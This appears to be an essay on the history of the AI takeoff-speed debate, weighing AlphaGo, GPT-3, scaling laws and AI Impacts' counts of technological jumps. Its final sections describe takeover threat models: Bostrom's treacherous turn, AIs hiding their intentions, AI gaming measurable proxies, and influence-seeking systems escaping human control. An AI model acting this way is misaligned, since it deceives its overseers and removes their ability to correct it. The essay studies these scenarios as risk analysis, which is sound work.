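Wei Dai's objection weakens the idea that nobody examined the classic arguments, but it doesn't explain why examining them made so little difference. This was partly because people who noticed a flaw did not always become less worried. Wei Dai was pessimistic about AI for reasons he thought the classic arguments did not fully capture, so he could criticise them without wanting anyone to relax. The criticisms were also scattered through years of posts and comments. A newcomer could find Bostrom's case in one book, but would have had to search for the replies and judge which mattered.

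Wei Dai credited Garfinkel with criticising the arguments more systematically and prominently than others had. But Hanson's critique had also been prominent, at least in 2008, so lack of attention can't be the whole reason it failed to persuade. Garfinkel said he felt something had gone wrong in how people formed their views, but he wasn't sure what. He saw no clear reason why Christiano's 2018 essay against a fast takeoff could not have appeared in the mid-2000s.

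## Did deep learning change minds?

Perhaps the arguments for gradual progress stayed much the same while the evidence for them improved. Between 2012 and 2022, deep learning took over most of AI research. Researchers trained neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple adjustable units, on large numbers of examples instead of writing rules and facts into programs by hand. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 about machines nobody had built, but people could now watch AI improve and use what they saw to consider who had been right.

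Some of the best-known deep learning results looked like jumps, and Yudkowsky cited them as evidence for his side of the debate. This counts against the idea that deep learning explains why gradual views caught on around 2018, because the results would need to have looked gradual and come before opinion shifted.

### Image recognition in 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students released in 2009. From 2010, teams competed each year to write the program that labelled the pictures most accurately. The best program got about 28% wrong in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet, which got 16.4% wrong.

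The deep learning boom surprised most of the field. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li recalls that people "did not believe in data" before ImageNet, and the dataset drew little attention in its first couple of years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was about three years ahead of the earlier trend. The error rate fell by about 2.4 percentage points between the first two contests and by 9.4 points in the next year, which is nearly four years of progress in one. Because halving a 2% error rate is harder than going from 50% to 49%, AI Impacts also tried two scales that give more weight to reducing errors that are already rare. On those scales AlexNet was four and six years ahead. Two earlier contests are too few to show which scale is right.

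The Toronto team published its method, and others soon copied and improved it. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* reports that the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's level halved every 16 months, eventually falling to 1/44 of its 2012 level. Cheaper hardware alone would have cut the cost elevenfold over the same period. This pattern of one large step followed by many smaller ones that spread quickly is close to how Hanson described innovation in general.

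Nobody in the takeoff debate seems to have changed sides over AlexNet, though it came out before both Yudkowsky's 2013 report and Bostrom's book.

### AlphaGo

The board game Go was much harder for computers than chess. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in all five formal games, though Fan won two of five faster informal ones. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

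Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, wrote that everything about AlphaGo matched his "local" model of AI progress. He said one company with a big insight had leapt ahead of everyone else, even though it had published how the October version worked. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs, and it had used few of their refinements. AlphaGo's learning methods resembled those of an earlier DeepMind system that had taught itself dozens of Atari games from pixels. Hanson had expected AI firms to start trading components as the technology improved, but Yudkowsky saw no sign of this.

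He also thought AlphaGo showed how briefly an AI stays near human level. He estimated that it had been about as good as the best human players for one week in late January. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game with some strange moves, he added a note to the article admitting that machines might stay partly superhuman but still beatable for longer than he had thought.

Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *How Different AGI Software* by comparing firms with nations. A small team working in secret can greatly improve one product, but a nation grows much more steadily because it combines the work of a great many teams. A nation would also hurt itself badly by refusing to share with other nations. Hanson saw a Go program as like a single product, while an AI able to do nearly all the mental work in an economy would have a scope more like a nation's, so he expected it to need many teams too. He asked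 anyone who thought AI software was different to collect data on many software projects and show that some combined unusually wide scope with unusually large jumps.

A reader there offered one small piece of such data, from a program that had recently beaten the best human players of Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program had gained about 400 points in the year before on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. A couple of changes were worth 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many were smaller. If "a couple" means two, they supplied 40% of the gain. That is lumpier than Hanson's general picture, but no single change supplied most of the gain.

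Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend depends on whose estimate of the trend one uses. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest earlier programs, also thought it would take about ten years. But in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only a year too early. Yudkowsky later remembered skilled forecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. Forecasts on two public sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, put its chance at about 65% on the eve of the match, when its win over Fan was public knowledge.

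DeepMind also put far more into Go than anyone had before. It had 15 to 20 people on the project, while one or two people at Facebook had built a strong rival program. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, points out that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware raised its Elo rating only linearly or more slowly. But linear Elo gains can be large, since a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead a hundred times as much. Between its smallest and largest hardware, AlphaGo's rating rose from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the distance from amateur to professional. According to *Continuity Assumptions*, AlphaGo's jump looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort instead of dates.

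This supports Hanson only up to a point. If a rich company can take up a neglected problem and make years of progress in months, the rest of the world is still surprised. In a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021 that discussed AlphaGo at some length, Christiano argued that a technology is easier to improve when people have spent little on it. He expected the industry to have spent trillions of dollars on AI by the time it was close to transforming the world, so that no newcomer could find such easy improvements. The argument is sensible, but it depends on a forecast about investment that AlphaGo could not confirm.

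Hanson barely changed his view. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he readily called AlphaGo a lump, since it departed from equal progress by all teams at all times. But he thought it was consistent with the lumpiness of the previous 70 years of computing. He also recalled that people had pointed to impressive demonstrations in every earlier AI boom. In the 1960s, some thought a machine that could play chess could surely do anything.

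### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's next version, in October 2017, was a more direct test of Hanson's claim that an AI's knowledge matters more than its overall design. The first AlphaGo had begun by studying human games, while AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It used one neural network instead of two, ran on four of Google's specialised chips, and reached a superhuman level in three days. It was also stronger than every earlier version.

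Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, stressed that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and got a better player. He understood Hanson to have argued that the need for such knowledge would prevent rapid gains across many fields at once. He also noted that Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in two years, without any self-improvement of the kind he had described in 2008. He accepted that Go is a closed system in which a program can create its own practice games, but pointed out that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days.

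In his reply, Hanson said he had never denied that simple, general tools exist. Computer scientists have found many, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and each beats people at some tasks. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. But he argued that most useful software combines simple tools in very complicated ways, and that a system able to do most jobs in the economy would have to do the same. Discovering the last missing tool would therefore not let its owners overtake the world. He thought one simple program was hardly evidence either way, and suggested looking at how complex the strongest and broadest systems were.

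Some LessWrong readers thought he was treating weak evidence as no evidence. One who found Hanson more convincing overall said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI systems kept getting more capable over the long run without getting more complicated.

That was a good test, and AlphaGo Zero alone could not pass it, because most work lacks Go's exact rules, complete information and clear winner. But Hanson did concede part of the argument in his reply. If general methods can replace expert knowledge in one field after another, a company with the best method needs to buy much less from specialists, even if no single program can do everything.

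### Scaling laws and GPT-3

The broad systems that Hanson had asked about soon arrived. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but had nearly the same design.

Between the two releases, researchers at OpenAI published what are now called scaling laws. They found that a model's "loss" falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger models, more text and more "compute", the total amount of calculation done in training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next.

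Suppose that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, which is close to the reported result. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. To halve the loss, a developer would need 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. A model with a loss of 2, in the usual units, typically gives the right word a probability of e^(−2), or 13.5%. Cutting that loss by 11% raises the probability to about 17%.

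A curve like this has no sudden jump, and the gains come from something anyone with enough money can buy. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between those two systems, or roughly tenfold a year. If it had doubled every two years, it would have grown only about sixfold. Most of the increase came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Much of what looked like a series of breakthroughs was therefore also a steep but fairly steady rise in spending. Leads did not last long either. Within two years of GPT-3, Google, DeepMind and Meta had all trained language models about as large or larger.

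All of this fits Hanson's view. But the same simple design could now translate, answer questions, do some arithmetic and write short programs, and OpenAI had not bought a separate component for each task. Developers were making systems more capable without making them much more complicated, which is what the LessWrong reader had asked to see.

Hanson could answer that GPT-3 was complicated, because its 175 billion learned numbers held a great deal of detail. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it also depended on knowledge that people had written down. Both points gave him some reason to say that content matters. But the need for content did little to slow GPT-3, which was trained on a large part of the internet in a single run, without the hand-entered facts that Lenat had thought must come first.

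GPT-3 did not persuade everyone at once. The independent writer Gwern (2022) recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many people at first thought it absurd to train such a large model for moderate gains on tests. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern was more impressed that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, an ability nobody had predicted. But Gwern doubted in 2020 that many organisations would change their research plans because of GPT-3.

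### How smooth progress can look sudden

Smooth progress in prediction can make a model suddenly more useful. Suppose a task has n steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p^n.

| Success on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
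| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When a model's accuracy on single steps improves from 90% to 99%, its success rate on a 100-step task rises from practically zero to more than a third. Someone who needs the whole task done therefore sees a much larger change than someone who measures single steps.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example was arithmetic with several digits. The next year Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, scores stay near zero as models get larger, then rise sharply. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for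 each correct digit, the same models' scores rose gradually with size.

Their argument explains many of the jumps, but a jump in an all-or-nothing score can still matter. A bank can't use a total with one wrong digit, and a computer program usually has to work as a whole. In some small networks, accuracy on simple mathematical problems also rises suddenly while measurements of their internal workings change smoothly. In *The scaling hypothesis*, iohanngrig makes the general point that a smooth loss curve can hide jumps in ability.

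In 2025 and 2026, researchers still disagree about what should count as emergence, though less about the facts. Both sides can accept that loss falls smoothly and that some scores rise steeply. Neither has a reliable general way to predict how low the loss must go before a particular new ability becomes useful.

GPT-3 didn't settle the dispute between gradualists and their critics. In late 2021 a gradualist plotted its results on a standard test of text prediction and found it only one or two years ahead of the trend. Critics replied that nobody cares about the test itself, and that no one had used the trend in 2018 to predict what a model like GPT-3 could do. Yudkowsky similarly expected that people would be able to find smooth trend lines behind almost any event afterwards, even the end of the world, but that they could not have used those lines to predict when it was coming.

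Christiano thought GPT-3 fitted his expectations much better than Yudkowsky's, and he asked for predictions in advance. They found one question on which they clearly differed: whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Anyone who had trusted the two men equally should then have trusted Yudkowsky about twice as much, a real but small shift for a dispute this large. The question was also about how often AI surprises people in one field, so the result was little evidence about who would hold power after a takeoff.

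### What Yudkowsky thought he had got wrong

Yudkowsky changed his mind during these years, but mostly away from Hanson's view. In his 2017 post he admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he said that events from 2015 to 2020 had gone further in his direction than he had argued, "which sure is a case of me being wrong". In 2008 he had based his case mostly on self-improvement. He had not expected such simple systems to become so general, or to gain so much from extra compute alone.

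He drew one conclusion from this that brought him a little closer to the gradualists. If developers can reach human level or somewhat beyond just by scaling up, AI might stay at that level for a while before any explosion begins. He found this more plausible than he had in 2008, though he wasn't sure it would help anyone.

Christiano rejected the rest of this account. He told Yudkowsky that any predictions for 2015 to 2020 one could have drawn from Yudkowsky's views would have been more wrong than right, and that Yudkowsky greatly overestimated how far DeepMind's game-playing programs had broken the trend.

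I think they could disagree so completely because "Hanson's side" and "Yudkowsky's side" each combine several claims. Yudkowsky was right that general learning methods would beat hand-entered knowledge, and that one system could learn many tasks without a market in components. Hanson was right that a lot of progress would come from hardware and many modest improvements, and that rivals would quickly catch up with a leader. By 2022 neither man could point to a test of recursive self-improvement, the main claim behind the 2008 argument for a fast takeoff.

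Deep intuitions may also have mattered more than any of these results. According to *Continuity Assumptions*, researchers' sense of whether the world moves smoothly or in jumps comes from a lifetime of doing mathematics and science. One event changes it little, and clever people can usually reinterpret the event to fit. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's responses to AlphaGo are easy to read as examples of this.

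### The dates

The larger problem with deep learning as an explanation is timing. Garfinkel pointed out that machine learning had largely overtaken older, hand-built AI by the time *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. AlexNet was two years old by then, and DeepMind had already shown a program learning Atari games. Bostrom's readers could have asked immediately what deep learning implied about takeoff. Garfinkel wished people had put more effort into this in the years just after the book, when they could have restated its arguments for systems that learn from data.

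The results that best support gradual progress came too late to have started the change of opinion. Christiano published his essay on takeoff in February 2018. OpenAI's figures on the growth of compute followed in May, GPT-2 in 2019, and the scaling laws and GPT-3 in 2020. Some people date the change even earlier. A researcher who replied to Garfinkel remembered hearing from people, including staff at important organisations, that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture of AI risk. This was in the summer of 2017, a few months before AlphaGo Zero.

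The main new evidence before opinion shifted was AlexNet, the Atari programs and AlphaGo. AlexNet changed nobody's mind in the debate, and Yudkowsky could reasonably say that the other two supported his view that takeoff would be fast. If people had been following the headlines, they should have moved towards his view in 2016 and 2017.

Deep learning could still have helped indirectly, by making gradual progress easier to imagine. In 2008 a reader had to imagine advanced AI from nothing, and a sudden insight in a small laboratory was as easy to imagine as anything else. By 2016 readers could naturally picture a larger version of existing systems, with weaker versions on sale before it. Garfinkel mentions that people became more optimistic as they noticed how machine learning differed from older AI. But, as he said of Christiano's essay, the arguments themselves could have appeared long before.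 GPT-3 and the scaling laws may have strengthened gradual views people already held, but they can't be why those people first adopted them.

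## What did Christiano and Grace add in 2018?

On 24 February 2018, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace each published an essay on how suddenly AI would become powerful. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) said that she and Christiano had thought of writing much the same thing at the same time.

Christiano and Grace were both insiders in AI safety, so neither could be mistaken for someone who wanted the field to stop work and wait. Christiano worked on safety at OpenAI, where he had helped develop a way of training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. He had also done research with Yudkowsky's institute. Grace ran AI Impacts, had earlier worked for the same institute, and had led the LessWrong reading group on *Superintelligence*.

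Christiano wrote that he saw Hanson as a central example of someone who expects a slow takeoff. But he disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that minds are messy and have many parts, and he thought these claims distracted from the strongest part of the argument. His essay left out brain emulation, the distant dates and the market in AI components.

Grace was disappointed that years of debate had changed so few minds. Much of the evidence seemed to exist only in private conversations, and she wanted to write it down. She found none of the arguments for a sudden jump very convincing. But many people who had thought about the question still gave a local takeoff a substantial probability, so she assumed she was missing something.

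### A prediction about world output

Christiano thought the two sides disagreed mainly about what the world would look like just before anyone built a superintelligent AI. He expected that weaker AI would already have transformed the economy, and that governments and companies would be scrambling to react. In his account, the other side expected the world to look much as it did in 2018, except that somebody would be about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

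Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, turned this into a prediction that world output will complete a doubling in four years before it starts its first doubling in one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output was growing at about 3% a year, so Christiano was predicting several years of growth at about six times the normal rate before anything faster.

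Christiano called this a slow takeoff. One reader objected that the name suggests human-level robots living among people for decades, whereas Christiano meant a few years of upheaval.

Hanson had never offered a test this definite, and his own forecast might fail it. He expected the economy's doubling time to fall from about 15 years to a month or less, and the change to take a few years at most. Suppose the growth rate is multiplied by the same number, x, every year. The number of doublings in a given year is then proportional to x − 1, and the number in the four years before it is proportional to 1 − x^(−4). The four-year doubling comes first only if the second number is at least as large as the first, which requires x to be below about 1.93. Going from a 15-year to a one-month doubling time means multiplying the growth rate by 180, which takes about eight years even at 1.93 times a year,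 longer than Hanson expected.

By this measure Hanson's transition would probably count as fast, even though Christiano put him on the slow side. The test measures how abruptly the whole economy speeds up, but Hanson cared most about whether one project would get far ahead of everyone else. An economy can speed up abruptly without that happening.

AI can also improve smoothly and still fail the test. A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* used a simple model in which AI does the same work as people and its output is added to theirs. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1, because the total then grows from 2 to 4 over the next year. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2 in those four years, just short of a doubling. Other growth rates give very different results.

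| AI output is multiplied each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 185% |
| 3 | 1 | 98% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.125 | 12% |

If AI output grows tenfold every year, the economy looks almost normal until a year before it doubles. So someone who believes that AI progress will be continuous still has to argue that it will be slow enough for Christiano's prediction to come true.

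Christiano revived the gradual view but was much less confident in it than Hanson had been. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, and gave 10–20% to something as extreme as Yudkowsky described. Hanson had put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single AI below 1%. Anyone who adopted Christiano's numbers therefore still had good reason to prepare for a fast takeoff.

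Yudkowsky disliked the use of world output. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which records his comments on the essay, he said he expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. He thought regulators and slow-moving companies would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. For example, AI could learn to translate perfectly without removing the legal barriers to trade and migration.

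Yudkowsky's argument about regulation is a serious objection to using world output as a warning sign. If he is right, AI in the laboratories could improve smoothly for years while the economy looked normal, and growth figures would not reveal the progress. The argument is a weaker objection to Christiano's prediction, which would turn out false if Yudkowsky is right. A bigger problem with the prediction is that nobody can refute it until either output doubles in a single year or everyone is dead.

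### The worse version first

Christiano's main argument was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so it usually comes first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect on the world. He thought most of the history of technology fitted this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano also made an economic argument. If a project could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. Hanson had argued from how innovations accumulate and leak, while Christiano argued that investors would not pass up such large profits. His argument holds only if investors can foresee the opportunity.

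Yudkowsky attacked the second step, arguing that an earlier system might contain 95% of the technology and have much less than a tenth of the effect. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and a tenth as many transactions. The atomic bomb had raised the same difficulty for Hanson. Christiano at least answered it directly, arguing that incomplete AI would be useful in its own right. The claim that it would be useful enough to double the economy is an assumption about AI that the history of other technologies doesn't establish.

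Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If the AI just before human level is like a chimpanzee, it won't be worth much to anyone, and the next step will come as a shock. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* roughly estimates that this step would take about a year if AI research since 1955 kept to the same proportions as animal evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution.

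Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and breeding rather than for skill at science or technology, so it could leave out simple changes that would have made them far better inventors. AI developers want useful systems and will look for those changes. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, its sales leap from almost nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit would have hired them years before.

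Hanson had explained the human lead by arguing that genes could not pass between species, and later that humans had learned to share culture. Christiano's reply goes further by explaining why the same kind of jump is less likely when somebody is deliberately looking for the improvement. When a reader asked about the gap between an average person and John von Neumann, whose brains were about the same size, Christiano agreed that his answer was somewhat weaker for differences among people, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability.

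Yudkowsky thought the reply missed the point. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced a fairly small set of genetic changes that turned an animal good at a few things into one able to learn almost anything. Such changes were therefore possible, in his view, and an AI developer might come across one too.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* examined Christiano's reply at length because it was influential but few people had studied it closely. The writer came away thinking a very fast takeoff was slightly more likely. Under a related post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, a commenter objected that the answer was obviously yes, since humans evolved. He thought the useful question was whether developers would fail to find the equivalent changes to AI. I think he's right, and that this leaves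 Christiano's reply incomplete. Developers who want a useful system have a reason to search for such changes, but even a simple change can be very hard to find.

Christiano also argued that self-improvement would be gradual, because an AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before one that is great at it. Programmers already used software to write better software, and he expected AI's contribution to grow until people contributed very little. Progress would accelerate throughout this process without a sudden jump.

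Yudkowsky returned to his nuclear reactor analogy, in which multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to completely different results. He accepted that a mediocre self-improver would come first, perhaps by a month or even an hour. Christiano needed it to come years earlier, which the order of events alone can't establish. Christiano's case for a gap of years depends on the economic argument that a mediocre AI researcher would be worth a great deal of money, so people would already be paying for one.

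Garfinkel remarked that the essay could have appeared in the mid-2000s, and that is true of nearly all of it. For example, noticing what evolution had or hadn't selected chimpanzees for didn't require neural networks. The main exception is a passage in which Christiano considers whether training a much larger model would cause a jump, which would have been hard to imagine in 2005.

### Counting jumps

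Hanson had claimed that large jumps in technology are rare, but he supported this with citation statistics and a graph of locomotives he described from memory. AI Impacts tried to count the jumps. It measured each one in years of earlier progress in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly what this debate calls human-level AI).

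Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine arrived 95 years early.

By 2018, AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and knew of several other likely ones. It left out cases where something goes from zero to one, since the first scooter of a new brand, for example, is infinitely far ahead of that brand's trend. It concluded that big jumps were extremely rare, and that anyone who expected one in AI needed a reason to think AI was different.

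The full count came later, in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept expanding until 2020. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. AI Impacts called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
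|---|---|---|
| All jumps found | 88 | 39 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with any jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with a robust jump | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large robust jumps. The researchers picked trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. They found no jump of ten years or more in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and none from AlexNet in image recognition.

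These results can sound reassuring or alarming depending on the unit of measurement. Large robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of any one trend, and about 1.4% of new records were such jumps, but nearly a third of the trends contained at least one. The last figure is the most relevant to worries about AI because it covers the whole development of a technology, although the selection of cases inflates it. *a prior for technological discontinuities* separately counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those survived closer study, that would leave four in 50, or 8%, which the writer thought might still be an overestimate. A risk of 8% is low enough to support Grace's scepticism about a jump, but far too high to ignore if the jump could end in disaster.

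The individual cases are more informative than the totals. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, some of which were jumps in things few people needed. The *Great Eastern*, an 1850s steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer liked the idea, and it lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun, used in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a long document sooner.

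Other cases show how a gradual trend can cause a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they had gradually become about four times as fast as the liners. The record for crossing the Atlantic therefore jumped by centuries of progress at the previous rate. Intercontinental missiles caused another jump in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to beat the record by a wide margin.

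This is close to what Yudkowsky feared. AI could get steadily better at parts of a job for years without being able to do the whole job, and then do it far better than people once it can. Grace pointed out that someone watching the range and speed of rockets could have predicted the missile jump. That is somewhat reassuring, but only if people know which measurements to watch and where the threshold lies.

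Nuclear weapons made the largest jump of practical importance. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, which put them roughly 7,000 years ahead of the trend. They used a newly discovered source of energy and could not work below a threshold set by physics, and governments spent an enormous amount of money on them as soon as they realised such weapons were possible. People who expect a jump in AI can argue that some of these conditions apply to AI too.

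### Eleven reasons to expect a jump

AI Impacts also listed eleven arguments that AI would be an exception, with a reply to each. Several of the arguments repeat disputes from 2008. On self-improvement, AI Impacts replied, much as Hanson had, that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow strong enough to dominate the world. It acknowledged that a quantitative model of the loop might change its view.

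One new argument was that developers could copy a human-level AI onto many computers as soon as they built it. AI Impacts answered that this is true of all software. A company can copy a better audio player onto millions of machines, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore enlarge an existing jump but not cause one. The same reply applies to the worry that a project with enough computing power to train an AI would have enough to run huge numbers of them.

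AI Impacts thought two arguments for a sudden jump in AI progress were weak, but could imagine evidence that would make them stronger. The first was that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm that somebody will suddenly discover, though people have discovered many simple things before and jumps are still rare. The second was that larger brains might be disproportionately more capable, so an AI would leap ahead once it got more hardware. But, as a commenter in Grace's reading group had said, if more hardware helped that much for so little money, developers would already be using it.

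Several of the remaining arguments involve thresholds, where gradual improvement can have sudden effects. Boats can improve gradually, but one still reaches the next island for the first time on a particular day. A self-driving car has to be good at every part of driving before anyone lets it drive alone, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts, such as noticing bicycles. In a world run by humans, an AI system that becomes slightly better than a human might suddenly become very valuable.

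The page replied to the last of these that people vary widely and jobs contain many tasks, so machines would overtake different people at different tasks at different times. To address thresholds in general, it imagined a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build one. Bullets may suddenly get much faster, but the gun's price rises so much that buyers see no sudden jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons may have followed this pattern, since they were far more powerful for their weight but not clearly cheaper for the same destruction.

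This reply is clever and, as far as I can tell, the most original on the list. It applies only when people know about the threshold and can reach it by spending more. Nobody predicted that GPT-3 would learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, so nobody could have spent more to get that ability sooner. A government might also care far more about having the weapon first than about value for money.

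AI Impacts acknowledged that some of its replies were provisional. It had not investigated whether AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, was a jump in the range of games one system could play. It also did not claim to have settled the question, and it invited readers to send better arguments.

### Danger without a jump

A reader could accept the arguments so far and conclude that AI was nothing to worry about. Hanson had more or less encouraged that conclusion, and *Superintelligence* seemed to support it, because the catastrophe Bostrom described depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

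Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, worked out where the jump was needed. Tom Adamczewski did this research at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom was director. Bostrom's book centred on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Adamczewski argued that three of the steps from a failure of alignment to catastrophe assume a jump:

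- **A single AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.** It would have to be far more capable than the next best AI, and gradual progress tends to produce close rivals.
- **People can't solve alignment by trial and error.** If progress is gradual, they can learn from the failures of weaker systems.
- **The AI makes a "treacherous turn".** This is Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. With gradual progress, clumsier AIs should try this earlier and get caught.

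"Assume" may be slightly too strong. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* was partly a response to talk of such a shift, and it distinguished a jump from very fast continuous progress. If capability doubles every month, a leader six months ahead is 64 times as capable as its nearest rival, even without a jump.

The other two steps also hold in a weaker form. One reader of Adamczewski was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would leave enough time for trial and error, but was less confident about shorter ones. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide 95% of its intentions would know it might be caught and so would wait, which means people might never see the failed attempts that were supposed to warn them.

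Christiano and Grace kept the concern about alignment without assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Christiano had already done this in his 2014 essay *Three impacts of machine intelligence*. He predicted that AI would speed up economic growth at least tenfold, that wages for human work would fall very far, and that human values would no longer be the only ones shaping the future. Only people now steer society towards goals. If machines make most of the decisions and their goals differ from ours, society may gradually move towards theirs.

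In the earlier argument, the dangerous gap is between the best AI and the second best, but here it is between AI systems in general and people. Humans could have little say even if ten thousand AIs were competing and none was ahead of the others. Hanson relied on trade and leaking secrets to keep power spread out, but in this case they would spread it among the AIs.

Christiano described how this might happen in *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, a year after *Takeoff speeds*. In one of his two stories, people train AI to achieve whatever they can easily measure. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise a company's profits than to improve its customers' lives. AI gets extremely good at improving these measures. For a while people grow richer and are mostly pleased, but the figures they rely on mean less and less, and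 the systems become too complicated for anyone to correct. Attempts at reform have to overcome millions of AIs working towards the old targets.

The other story is about AI systems that seek influence. Training rewards good performance, and a system seeking influence would perform well to gain people's trust. Developers might therefore produce many such systems without noticing. These systems behave well while people can still replace them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes some of them to fail, those failures put others into unfamiliar situations, and people can't regain control. The final stage is sudden, but it doesn't require a sudden improvement in AI.

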